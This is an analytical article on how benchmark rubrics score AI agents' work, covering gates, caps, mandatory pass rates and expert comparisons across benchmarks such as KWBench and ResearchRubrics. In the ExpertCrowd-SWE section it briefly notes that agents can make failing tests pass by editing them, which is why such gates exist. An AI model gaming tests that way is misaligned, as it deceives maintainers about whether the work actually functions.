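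Gates can also change a ranking when there are few tasks. Liu and colleagues tested seven systems on the 11 projects, and two of the 77 final scores were zero, Kimi K3's on the refinancing project and GLM 5.2's on a drug-safety report. Fatal gates probably caused both zeros, since the two systems averaged 44 and 51 out of 100, respectively, on the intermediate steps of those projects. Kimi K3 finished one point behind Qwen 3.8 Max overall. It would have finished ahead with a score of just over 11 on the refinancing project, where the other six systems scored between 28 and 42.

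### Caps

A cap is milder. It lets an output that fails a mandatory criterion keep some of its points, up to a ceiling. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use caps and gates together on 100 programming tasks. Experienced engineers wrote each task as a request to change an existing piece of software, and the grading imitates a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts. Some criteria are "blockers", which the change must meet to score well, and some tasks also have gates:

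**0, if any gate fails**

**the smaller of S and κ, if a blocker fails**

**S, otherwise**

The cap κ is below 1 and can differ from task to task. The paper gives 0.60 as an example. If the supplier rubric's mandatory criteria were blockers with that cap, all three memos would tie at 0.60. A would keep its score because it fails none of the blockers, B is already at the cap, and C would drop from 0.80.

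The tie occurs because the cap is too high. To rank every adequate output above every inadequate one, the cap must be lower than the lowest score an adequate output can get, which is T / (T + E). For the supplier rubric, this is 15 / 25, or 0.60. With a cap of 0.50, A would score 0.60 and the other two would tie at 0.50. Task authors who use caps therefore need to work out what a bare minimum solution would score before choosing the cap.

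Gates in ExpertCrowd-SWE cover conditions that a maintainer would insist on however good the rest of the work is. A typical gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests unchanged, because an agent can make a failing test pass by editing it. Blockers cover essential properties of the change itself, but if one fails, the rest of the work may still have some value.

Blockers reduced the score in 7.8% of 3,495 runs, and gates set it to zero in 2.3%. The strongest models lost the most because they had more points to lose. Without caps and gates, Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise 3.7 points from 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's would rise 2.9 points from 63.7%, but the ranking of the seven models would stay the same. A few zeros make much less difference across 100 tasks with five attempts each than across 11 projects. The effect on individual runs is larger, with those that hit the cap losing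 0.21 to 0.27 on average, depending on the model.

### Trees

Some rubrics arrange their criteria in a tree, with the whole task at the top, its parts as branches, and the individual checks as leaves. Scoring starts at the leaves and moves up to the whole task, and each score above the leaves depends on the items directly below it.

Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for agents that search the web, uses a rule called gate-then-average. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, apply the same strategy to 420 tasks that span several websites, and write it out as a formula. At each branch the score is:

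**0, if any critical item below it scores less than 1**

**the average of the non-critical items, if every critical item scores 1**

**1, if every critical item scores 1 and there are no non-critical items**

"Critical" here means mandatory. Under this rule A's memo passes the gate but scores zero, because the average covers only the optional criteria and A meets none of them. B and C fail the gate, so all three memos tie at zero. The rule gives no credit for adequacy alone, whereas Maloo's formula does through its starting value of 0.40.

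In a tree, a failed critical check also zeroes the branch that contains it, but it zeroes the whole score only if every branch between it and the top is critical too. Suppose the supplier rubric had three non-critical branches for prices, delivery and the recommendation, each with one critical check. C would score 1 for prices, 0 for delivery and 1 for the recommendation, for an average of 0.67. In CAP, a language model decides which items are critical when it writes the grading program, so these settings should be checked carefully before anyone treats the scores as measures of adequacy.

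Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, found gate-then-average too harsh for their benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks. In one of them, an agent had to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle but put it in the wrong place and left a related timing diagram unchanged. Gate-then-average would give this attempt zero, the same as doing nothing. They replaced the gate with a subtraction:

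**score = M − 0.3 × (1 − O), or 0 if the result is negative**

M is the average score of the critical items and O is the average of the non-critical ones. Optional criteria can no longer add points, and missing them subtracts up to 0.3. A has M = 1 and O = 0, so it scores 0.70. C has M = 2/3 and O = 1, so it scores 0.67. B scores 0.33.

A narrowly ranks first here, but adding a mandatory criterion would reverse the order. An output that misses one of n mandatory criteria and meets everything else scores 1 − 1/n. That is 0.67 with three mandatory criteria, below the 0.70 for barely adequate work, but 0.75 with four. To keep adequate work ahead, the penalty applied to it must be smaller than 1/n, or below 0.2 with five mandatory criteria.

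Gandhi and colleagues tested their rubrics on 30 of the tasks. For each task, human annotators made two to four PowerPoint files, ranging from no progress to perfect completion. The rubric scores largely followed the intended order, with a Kendall's tau-b correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. This is good evidence that the scores track progress, but weaker evidence that they identify adequate work, since a file that shows "significant progress" may still be unfit to present.

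The table shows what each rule does to the same three memos.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weighted score, mandatory criteria worth 11 points each | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Maloo's gate | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted score plus zeroing gates | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cap of 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gate-then-average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
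| Gandhi and colleagues' subtraction | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Only the 11-point weights and the subtraction put A first and also score C above B, which was further from adequate. Both do so by a margin of about 0.03 or less, and both depend on the rubric being short.

### What partial credit preserves

A score of zero doesn't show how close an output came to full credit. This matters most when agents rarely produce complete work, because nearly all of their scores would then be zero. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the four weakest of the seven models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three (Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), whose scores are too close to separate.

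Counting only full credit would be misleading for those three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would look three times as good as Qwen 3.8 Max, with 3.0% against 1.0%, but they differ by only about ten full-credit runs out of 500 each. Partial credit uses information from every run, so a developer can tell whether a new version of a weak agent has improved long before it starts finishing tasks.

The case against gates is slightly weaker than these figures suggest. Full credit requires meeting every criterion, including those a maintainer does not need, so a gate on the mandatory criteria alone would probably leave fewer runs at zero. Partial credit is also more useful to a developer than to a user, because a maintainer who receives a change that scores 40% still has to finish the work or reject it.

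The choice can even change which agent looks best. Xu and colleagues found that the browser agent Comet averaged 48.0% but had a perfect score on only 6.0% of tasks, while another agent, Manus, averaged 23.0% and had a perfect score on 8.0%. The difference in averages is large, but the difference in perfect scores is within the margin of error. Each task scores at most 1, and a task that fails the top-level gate scores 0, so Comet must have passed that gate on at least 48% of the tasks. This includes any tasks with no critical items at the top level, which pass the gate automatically.

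Averaging across tasks brings back the problem that gates are meant to solve. Within one task, good formatting can't make up for a missing mandatory criterion. Across many tasks, excellent work on some can make up for inadequate work on others, because the average is a product:

**average score = mandatory pass rate × average score of the outputs that pass**

Under Maloo's formula, an agent that always writes a memo like A's averages 0.40, and so does an agent that writes a perfect memo four times out of ten and an inadequate one the other six. A manager could act on every memo from the first agent but would have to find and discard the inadequate ones from the second. Because both agents have the same average, an evaluator has to report the pass rate and the quality of the passing work separately.

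## Where ResearchRubrics and KWBench place current agents

Two numbers describe how often an agent's work is adequate and how close its adequate work comes to excellent. Its mandatory pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every mandatory criterion. Its quality given adequacy is the average share of optional criteria it meets on those tasks alone, so an agent can't raise this number by meeting optional criteria on tasks where it missed a mandatory one.

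You can't work out either number from an average weighted score, because it also includes points from inadequate outputs. Suppose three more agents write memos for the supplier task. Agent D's memos are always adequate but have only one of the five extras, so each earns 17 of the 25 points. Agent E never writes an adequate memo. Two-fifths of its memos are the same as C's, which scores 80%, and the rest are the same as B's, which scores 60%. Agent F writes a perfect memo half the time. The other half of the time, it gets the prices right, adds two extras and fails everything else, which earns 9 points.

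| | Average weighted score | Mandatory pass rate | Quality given adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent D | 68% | 100% | 20% |
| Agent E | 68% | 0% | nothing to measure |
| Agent F | 68% | 50% | 100% |

A gate takes away the inadequate outputs' points, but the average is then still a product of two unknowns.

In autumn 2025, the best research agent on ResearchRubrics had almost the same average as these three, 67.7%.

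### The ResearchRubrics score

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, collected 101 requests of the kind people bring to research agents, from historical analysis to apartment hunting. They wrote 2,593 criteria for them, between 20 and 43 per request, which took more than 2,800 hours. No language model wrote any of the criteria. One person drafted the request and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final changes. All three count as "experts", which here means people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing tasks and know the topic. They need not be specialists, though it may take a historian to decide which omissions ruin an answer about the causes of a war.

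Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, which determines whether it is mandatory. To be adequate, or "minimally viable", a report must meet every criterion weighted +4 or +5 and avoid every error weighted −4 or −5, any of which would make it harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Criteria weighted from −3 to +3 are optional.

In one task from Sharma and colleagues' dataset, a user wants an itinerary for July 4, 2025, in Washington, DC. A criterion worth +5 requires the plan to run from 9:00 AM or earlier until at least 10:00 PM. Another, worth −4, penalizes information from other years, such as the 2023 parade route. The harm test supports the second, since a family that follows an old route may miss the parade. The first is harder to defend, because a plan that starts at 10:00 AM can still make for a good holiday. If many of the mandatory criteria are like the first, a low mandatory pass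 rate on this benchmark would partly reflect the rubric writers' strictness.

Sharma and colleagues tested research agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, first with half marks for criteria that a report partly met, and then without half marks.

| | With half marks | Met or not met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (Google) | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

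The gap between the columns is half the value of the partly met criteria, so these criteria were worth roughly 12% to 16% of the available points, leaving penalties aside. This matters little for an average score but more for judging adequacy, because a report either mentions a drug's dangerous side effect clearly enough or it doesn't, and a grader who gives half a mark hasn't decided which.

The headline score lets points on some criteria make up for failures on others, and the paper gives no mandatory pass rate. An average of 67.7% is compatible with a mandatory pass rate of zero, or of 100% if the mandatory criteria carry no more than about two thirds of the points, so the agent could be D, E or F.

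### Newer scores on the same tasks

Sharma and colleagues presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but the agents they tested are now quite old. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), about a research agent from the Chinese company Meituan, gives scores from September 2026. LongCat scored 79.8%, ChatGPT's research agent 74.2%, Claude's 72.9% and Gemini's 64.9%. The report uses met-or-not-met verdicts, so the figure to compare these scores with is 61.5%, not 67.7%.

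The best score has risen by about 18 points in less than a year. The comparison is a little rough because LongCat's developers ran the test themselves, and only their own agent's score is certain to cover all 101 tasks. They took Claude's score from an outside source and could not check it task by task. Part of the gain comes from the software that plans and organizes the agent's research. When the developers changed only that software and kept an older LongCat model, the score rose from 60.3% to 71.9%.

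Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three openly available models on the same 101 tasks and got much lower scores, between 37% and 41%. Having each model combine eight of its own attempts into one report added 5 to 9 points. But they used a different judge, different models and different software, so the gap from LongCat's 79.8% can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

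Neither study gives a mandatory pass rate, so the 18 points could mean that far more reports are now adequate, or that reports with the same gaps have better synthesis and more examples.

### What the failure chart counts

The closest ResearchRubrics comes to separating the two is a chart of failures. Sharma and colleagues sort their criteria into six categories, including explicit requirements, implicit requirements (what a well-informed person would expect without asking), synthesis and communication quality. For each report, they calculate:

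**share of failures in a category = failed criteria in that category / all failed criteria**

ResearchRubrics then averages this over the tasks that have any criteria in the category. Implicit requirements and synthesis together account for 45% to 50% of failures. Communication quality accounts for less than 20%, which the paper takes as a sign that agents communicate well.

A category's share of failures depends on how many criteria it has. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria for implicit requirements and two for communication. If a report fails four of the implicit criteria and both communication criteria, communication accounts for only a third of the failures, even though the report failed that category completely.

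Newer scores suggest that the 2025 agents appeared to communicate better because communication has few criteria to fail. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives the share of points earned within each category, so the number of criteria doesn't matter. All four agents did worse on communication (53% to 64%) than on implicit requirements (60% to 80%). These are different agents, so the 2025 agents may really have communicated better, but that seems less likely.

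ResearchRubrics also contradicts itself on whether agents fail mandatory or optional criteria more often. Sharma and colleagues write in the text that agents reach moderate averages by "satisfying mandatory criteria while systematically missing optional quality dimensions," but in the chart's caption that mandatory criteria have "systematically higher failure rates across most dimensions", with implicit requirements as the exception.

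Both statements can be true if the caption's "failure rates" are shares of failures, which is all their formula computes. Suppose a rubric has eight mandatory and two optional criteria for explicit requirements, and a report fails two of the eight and one of the two. The mandatory criteria account for two thirds of the failures, even though the report met 75% of the mandatory criteria and only 50% of the optional ones. If they are literally failure rates, however, the claim in the text is wrong for most categories.

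The claim in the text has some support for implicit requirements, where optional criteria account for most of the failures, though this could be because most implicit criteria are optional. Sharma and colleagues then extend the claim to agents' scores in general, but the chart does not support that. Their published figures don't show whether research agents are mostly adequate but plain, or mostly polished but inadequate.

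### Mandatory criteria from expected mistakes

The gate in *KWBench*, which Maloo published in April 2026, makes it possible to separate the two numbers. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks, 185 of them from real incidents and the rest adapted from other benchmarks. The agent gets a request for a deliverable, usually with files, and is told to be thorough and specific. It can run code on every task, so failures can't be blamed on weak arithmetic.

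The request gives no indication of what kind of problem the agent faces. In one task, a sales executive celebrates closing an $85,000 deal with a financial company of 12,000 people. The files list six contacts at the customer, all users or technical evaluators. Nobody from procurement, legal, security or finance appears, so the customer hasn't begun the purchasing process, and the deal shouldn't go into the forecast as closed. According to Maloo, models tend to congratulate the team and plan the rollout.

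Maloo based the mandatory criteria on mistakes that agents were likely to make. The notes for each task describe how an experienced practitioner would reason and which errors to expect. Three language models each drafted a rubric from those notes, and Maloo chose among their criteria. The mandatory criteria were too easy if an answer with the expected errors would still pass. There are 1,131 mandatory criteria, about five per task. Of these, 28% explicitly check that the answer avoids a particular trap, and 15% require it to explain why something happens. One criterion in each task covers the easy facts in the files and mainly shows whether the agent read them.

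This applies the harm test. The weak point is that Maloo alone made the final choice of criteria, without the panel votes that Lawshe's method would call for. Practitioners did check that the scenarios were realistic and about the right difficulty.

### One task in full

Maloo gives the most complete description of the task about a performance improvement plan for the engineer who once sued an employer. The case file lists six incidents over four months, including public criticism of a colleague's work in a 147-member chat channel and a refusal to program with others. Three engineers have quit or transferred because of him. He is the only person who understands three critical systems, which have little or no usable documentation. He has said, "My last company tried to push me out too." Human resources has approved the plan, wants specific and measurable goals, and notes that lawyers will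 review the plan. The manager asks the agent to draft the goals.

The rubric has fifteen criteria:

| Mandatory | Good-to-have | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal depends on the engineer alone | Explains that this keeps him from blaming teammates | Offers neutral wording for the meeting |
| Every goal is objective, such as a document due by a date | Names the documents, such as step-by-step operating guides | Puts documentation ahead of new features |
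| Documenting the critical systems is a main goal | Recommends weekly check-ins | Has a junior engineer test the documents by using them |
| The response acknowledges the risk of a lawsuit and the need for a defensible record | Connects the plan to the firm's dependence on one person | Anticipates his objections |
| No goal relies on peer reviews or a manager's opinion | States that the purpose is a legal record and not reform | Says what happens if he misses a goal on day 30, 60 or 90 |

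All 16 models scored zero. They wrote conventional plans with goals like taking part constructively in code reviews and communicating professionally. The engineer could say that hostile colleagues shut him out of the reviews, and whether he communicates professionally is a matter of opinion. Some models mentioned documentation as a nice extra. The lawsuit was in the file, but the models treated it as background.

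Most of these criteria deserve to be mandatory. A goal that depends on hostile colleagues gives the engineer an argument, and he keeps his leverage if nobody makes him write anything down. The fourth criterion is more doubtful. A plan with the right goals would protect the firm even if the response never mentioned a lawsuit, so this criterion tests whether the agent shows its reasoning. It probably didn't change any result, because the models failed on the goals themselves.

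One of the good-to-have criteria may reward a mistake. An output could gain points for stating that the firm wants a legal record and doesn't expect the engineer to improve. If the engineer's lawyer obtained the document, that statement would be evidence that the firm had already decided to fire him, and the firm could lose the case because of it.

### What the 16 models did

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mandatory pass rate, 27.9%. Maloo also reports the average score of the outputs that pass, which is close to 83% for the leading models. That figure is not quality given adequacy, because every passing output gets 40 points just for passing. Optional criteria supply the other 60, so the share of them that the output meets is:

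**quality given adequacy = (average score of passing outputs − 40) / 60**

For Opus 4.6, this is (82.6 − 40) / 60, or 71%. Good-to-have criteria count for slightly more than ideal ones, as they do in the score. The table shows 7 of the 12 models for which Maloo gives full figures.

| | Mandatory pass rate | Quality given adequacy | Average score, zeros included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 71% | 22.6% |
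| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 74% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 71% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 61% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 14.9% | 70% | 12.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11.8% | 53% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.8% | 59% | 8.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus are a real example of two agents that can't be distinguished by their average scores. Gemini passed slightly more often, but Qwen's passing work met noticeably more of the optional criteria. The difference in pass rates is far too small to trust, because with about 220 tasks, chance alone can move a 15% rate by almost 5 percentage points in either direction.

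Much of the failed work was polished. On the 158 tasks where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. GPT-5.4 met 55%, and models in the middle of the ranking met 40% to 50%. A manager judging by thoroughness would have accepted many of these documents.

The models also passed different tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed the same 26 tasks, Opus passed another 35 that GPT failed, and GPT passed another 21 that Opus failed. Those 21 suggest that GPT has some strengths Opus lacks. Maloo proposes routing each task to the model that suits it, since the eight models with the widest coverage passed 113 tasks between them, or 50.7%. Reaching that figure would require someone to pick the right model, or recognize the adequate output, without seeing the rubric. Some of the difference between models may also be luck. Maloo ran every model three times but doesn't say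 how often a model passed the same tasks on each run, and two runs of one model might differ a good deal as well.

### How much the gate can bear

The 27.9% is slightly inflated because Maloo reports each model's best run out of three. The effect is small, since the best and worst runs usually differed by 1 to 3 points in average score.

Maloo gives pass rates of 64% for the 33 tasks that call for a hard judgment, and between 50% and 75% for each of the eight types of ordinary professional work, which cover 105 tasks. No single model can have achieved these rates, because they would require at least 73 passes even if it failed every remaining task, and Opus 4.6 had 61. The rates would make sense as the share of tasks that at least one of the eight models passed, which fits the total of 113. If so, the 67% for financial analysis means that about a third of those tasks were passed by none of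 the eight models, and it is little evidence of how reliable any one of them is.

All 16 models failed 107 of the tasks, but there is no human baseline to show how many of those an experienced manager would pass, so a reader can't tell hard tasks from unreasonable rubrics. Some mandatory criteria look like one expert's preferred solution. When a short seller (an investor who profits if a share price falls) publishes an attack on a company, the answer has to propose something like the company buying back its own shares. When a company is running out of money, the answer has to choose layoffs over a pay cut. Either may be good advice, but a capable adviser who disagreed would score zero.

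In *Models Solve Different Tasks*, a post on KWBench's website, Maloo defends the gate by pointing to the outputs that passed. On the 26 tasks that both leading models passed, their average scores were 0.816 and 0.819. Maloo argues that passing outputs would vary more in quality if the gate were too strict. That seems doubtful, because a gate that is too strict lets through only the outputs that suit the rubric's author, which should make them more alike. Two nearly equal averages are also weak evidence of how much individual outputs vary.

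The way Maloo calibrated the rubrics is another reason for caution. A good answer was supposed to meet all five mandatory criteria and three or four of the five optional ones. A superficial answer was supposed to fail one or two mandatory criteria and meet two or three optional ones. Maloo adjusted the criteria if imagined answers didn't fit this pattern. The real outputs came close to both targets. Adequate work from the leading models met about 70% of the optional criteria, and failing work met 40% to 60%. These results may therefore partly reflect the difficulty Maloo aimed for in the rubrics, rather than the agents' abilities.

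The low pass rates are better supported, at least as a description of these tasks. Maloo picked situations in which the obvious approach is wrong, and most professional work isn't like that, so the 72% failure rate is not a good estimate of how often an agent would fail at a routine task such as writing a summary.

### Adequacy or polish

ResearchRubrics and KWBench seem to describe opposite kinds of agent. Sharma and colleagues describe agents that cover the essentials but lack refinement, while Maloo describes agents that refine the wrong answer. Only Maloo supports the description with separate figures for the essentials and the refinement. The tasks may also explain some of the difference. Users in ResearchRubrics state much of what they need, and the newer agents score highest on explicit requirements, at 76% to 87%.

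Maloo concludes that models differ in which problems they recognize, but hardly at all in how well they do the work afterwards. The fixed 40 points in each passing score exaggerate this similarity by compressing scores into the upper part of the scale. Across the 12 models, passing scores range from 72% to 84%, while the share of optional criteria met ranges from 53% to 74%. That 21-percentage-point range is wider than the 17-point range in mandatory pass rates.

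The models compare differently by ratio, which is closer to what a user would notice. Out of 100 tasks like these, Opus 4.6 would produce 28 adequate outputs and GPT-OSS 120B would produce 11. Each adequate output would meet about seven of the ten optional criteria if it came from Opus and about six if it came from GPT-OSS. The stronger model would therefore produce about two and a half times as many adequate outputs, each meeting roughly one more optional criterion. In that sense, the models differ much more in how often their work is adequate than in how many optional criteria that work meets. This remains true after the correction for the fixed 40 points, but it rests on one benchmark, one author's choice of criteria and models from early 2026.

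Current models also differ widely in adequacy. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulated 56 nine-hour workdays at companies with 15 artificial colleagues. An agent solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Software does most of the checking by inspecting the results. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. All the requirements are mandatory, so the results do not measure polish.

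A Google DeepMind benchmark for work with drawings and scans splits its criteria by difficulty rather than by whether the client needs them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), it separates baseline checks that models should pass from harder ones that distinguish strong models, and its headline score covers only the harder ones. The top three models score 57%, 54% and 53%. These close scores don't show that the models produce similarly polished work, because a hard check can easily cover something the client can't do without.

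Sharma and colleagues could answer the question for research agents with the verdicts they already have on 303 reports from three agents. They would need to check which reports meet every criterion weighted +4 or +5 and avoid every error weighted −4 or −5, then count the optional criteria those reports meet.

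## Whether optional criteria measure excellence

KWBench's figures for quality given adequacy measure excellence only if an adequate output that meets more optional criteria is better work. Otherwise, the 71% for Claude Opus 4.6 is just a count of extras.

The assumption that optional criteria measure excellence is reasonable at the bottom of the scale. Agent D's memos are adequate but have only one of the five extras, and most managers would prefer the same memos with all five. The assumption is harder to defend when two outputs meet the same criteria, or when an output meets every criterion by including everything.

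### Three memos with full marks

Suppose two more agents, G and H, write memos that meet all eight criteria for the supplier task, so each scores 25 out of 25. One optional criterion is that the memo estimates how costs would change if demand rises. Agent G calculates that 10% more demand would add $18,000 to the bill. Agent H gives the same figure but also notices that the other supplier becomes cheaper once demand rises by 8%, and advises the manager to wait for next week's sales figures before signing. H's memo could change the decision, but it gets the same score as G's.

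Agent J's 40-page memo has a short summary, a 60-row table, cost estimates for fifteen levels of demand, 45 questions for the suppliers and a dated plan for the next eight months. It also scores 25, although a manager with ten minutes before a call would probably prefer just the three questions that matter.

The rubric's author could add a criterion for H's insight, but only after thinking of it or seeing it in someone's memo. Padding is easier to anticipate, and Sharma and colleagues allow negative criteria for verbosity. But an optional criterion can add or subtract at most 3 points, so a long report that loses 3 points for padding can regain them with one extra detail.

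### Longer reports score higher

The research agents in ResearchRubrics write reports of roughly 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 between a report's length and its score for the Gemini and ChatGPT agents, so length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in their scores (the correlation squared). The correlation was weakest for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports. Still, the link persists even though the judge checks specific criteria, which should leave less room for a general impression of thoroughness to affect the score.

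Sharma and colleagues give two possible explanations. Longer reports may contain more of what the criteria require, or the judge may be more likely to mark a criterion as met when a report is long. They lean toward the first explanation but concede that only a controlled experiment that varies a report's length while keeping its information the same could settle the question.

Longer reports aren't necessarily better, even if they do contain more. The medical answers described earlier gained points for naming an extra item without analyzing it, though this did little for the patient. A long report can deserve its points and still be worse to use, because most criteria are about what it contains, and few are about how quickly a reader can find the important part.

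### Asking experts which output is better

An evaluator can show an expert two outputs and ask which is better, instead of counting extras. This method, comparative judgment, goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they score each one separately. An expert can also prefer H's memo to G's without having predicted what would make it better.

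A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, each output has a strength s, and the probability that an expert prefers output i to output j is:

**P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)**

If H has a strength of 3 and G has a strength of 1, experts should prefer H to G three times out of four. The evaluator estimates the strengths that best fit the experts' choices.

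*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), from researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, compares this method with rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as redrafting a clause in a client's favor. The researchers needed outputs with a known order of quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate versions. The instructions it received set the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

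Practicing lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience then graded the work. On each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level against an expert-written rubric or picked the better output in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the order of the three levels. It is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for random orders. Comparisons averaged 0.908, roughly what a method would get by ordering the levels correctly on four tasks out of five and swapping two neighboring levels on the rest. Rubrics averaged 0.150, only a little better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.49 to 1.02. Rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.74 minutes per score, compared with 1.92 minutes per comparison.

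This is strong evidence that a rubric total can be a poor summary of overall quality, but the design probably favored comparisons over rubrics. One model wrote all three versions from the same documents, so they may have made many of the same points and differed mainly in depth and nuance, which are hard to put in a checklist. The researchers acknowledge that rubrics might do better on work that is strong in some respects and weak in others, and that the better versions may have had a recognizable style. The short times make the concern about style more serious, since a lawyer who chooses between two documents in two minutes probably hasn't checked the citations.

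The study also compares whole rubrics, without separating mandatory from optional criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about the optional ones. The researchers recommend comparisons as the default for evaluating legal work, and rubrics where people need to know why an output did well or badly.

Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* that criteria judged one at a time can miss how the parts of a strong response work together. They therefore average the rubric score with an overall score from a language model. When a request sets exact limits, such as a word count, the average also includes a score from code that checks them. On RewardBench v2, which tests how well a judge ranks responses, this method raised the score of one openly available Qwen model from 80.0 to 85.1. Some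 of the gain may be due to GPT-5, which wrote the rubrics.

### An output can lose and still be usable

Comparing two outputs doesn't show whether either is adequate. An expert would probably prefer C's supplier memo to B's because it stays within the budget, but the manager shouldn't rely on either. An adequate output can also lose to a better one.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of its tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked the deliverables without being told who had made them. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

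Patwardhan and colleagues then sampled the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad they were.

| Experts' rating of GPT-5's losing outputs | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | about 48% |
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% |
| Not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |

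About seven in ten of these ratings were for usable work. GPT-5 beat the professional on 39% of tasks, so it lost on at most 61%. If the sample is typical, at most about 18% of all its outputs both lost and were unfit for use. Judged by its win rate alone, GPT-5 would look much worse. However, the experts had no list of mandatory criteria, so they may have accepted work with hidden errors like the one in C's memo.

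Experts also favor polish. Claude Opus 4.1 won most often and was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy, followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by viewing its files as images, and to avoid padding, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients do care about layout, but optional criteria already cover extras such as tidy slides, so an expert's preference is not always a deeper measure of quality than a checklist.

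### Acceptance and rank in freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures both adequacy and relative quality. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare an agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

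Evaluators also compare the agents' work with each other's. These choices determine each agent's Elo score, a rating best known from chess that works much like the Bradley–Terry model. Human professionals have a score of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The 2025 results were:

| | Acceptance rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 |
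| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 |

The acceptance rates hardly separate these agents, since 2.5% of 240 projects is six and 0.8% is two. The Elo scores also include failed projects and show a clearer difference. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini implies that evaluators would prefer its work about 64% of the time.

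That doesn't mean Manus's work was more excellent. If at least one of two outputs would be rejected, evaluators prefer the one that is closer to being acceptable. They compare overall quality only when both would be accepted. This sensibly puts adequacy before polish, but in 2025 no two of these agents could both have succeeded on more than five projects. The Elo scores therefore mostly measured how close failing work came to being acceptable.

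Acceptance rates have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported 16.1% for the best agent, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the newer acceptance rates without Elo scores, so it doesn't show how the agents' accepted work compares in quality.

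The acceptance test is also stricter than a test of adequacy, because an agent's work passes only if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's work does. The rating scale has no category for work that is somewhat weaker but still usable, which is how GDPval's experts rated about half of GPT-5's losing outputs. Clients could therefore probably use more than 15.8% of Fable 5's work. But each project is well defined and self-contained, and Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tasks would not mean that an agent could take over a whole profession.

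Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but gave this up because a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One project requires a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a convincing image with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The image would have met a criterion that required only realism. To rule it out, the rubric's author would have had to foresee the use of an image generator and require that the image come from the 3D model.

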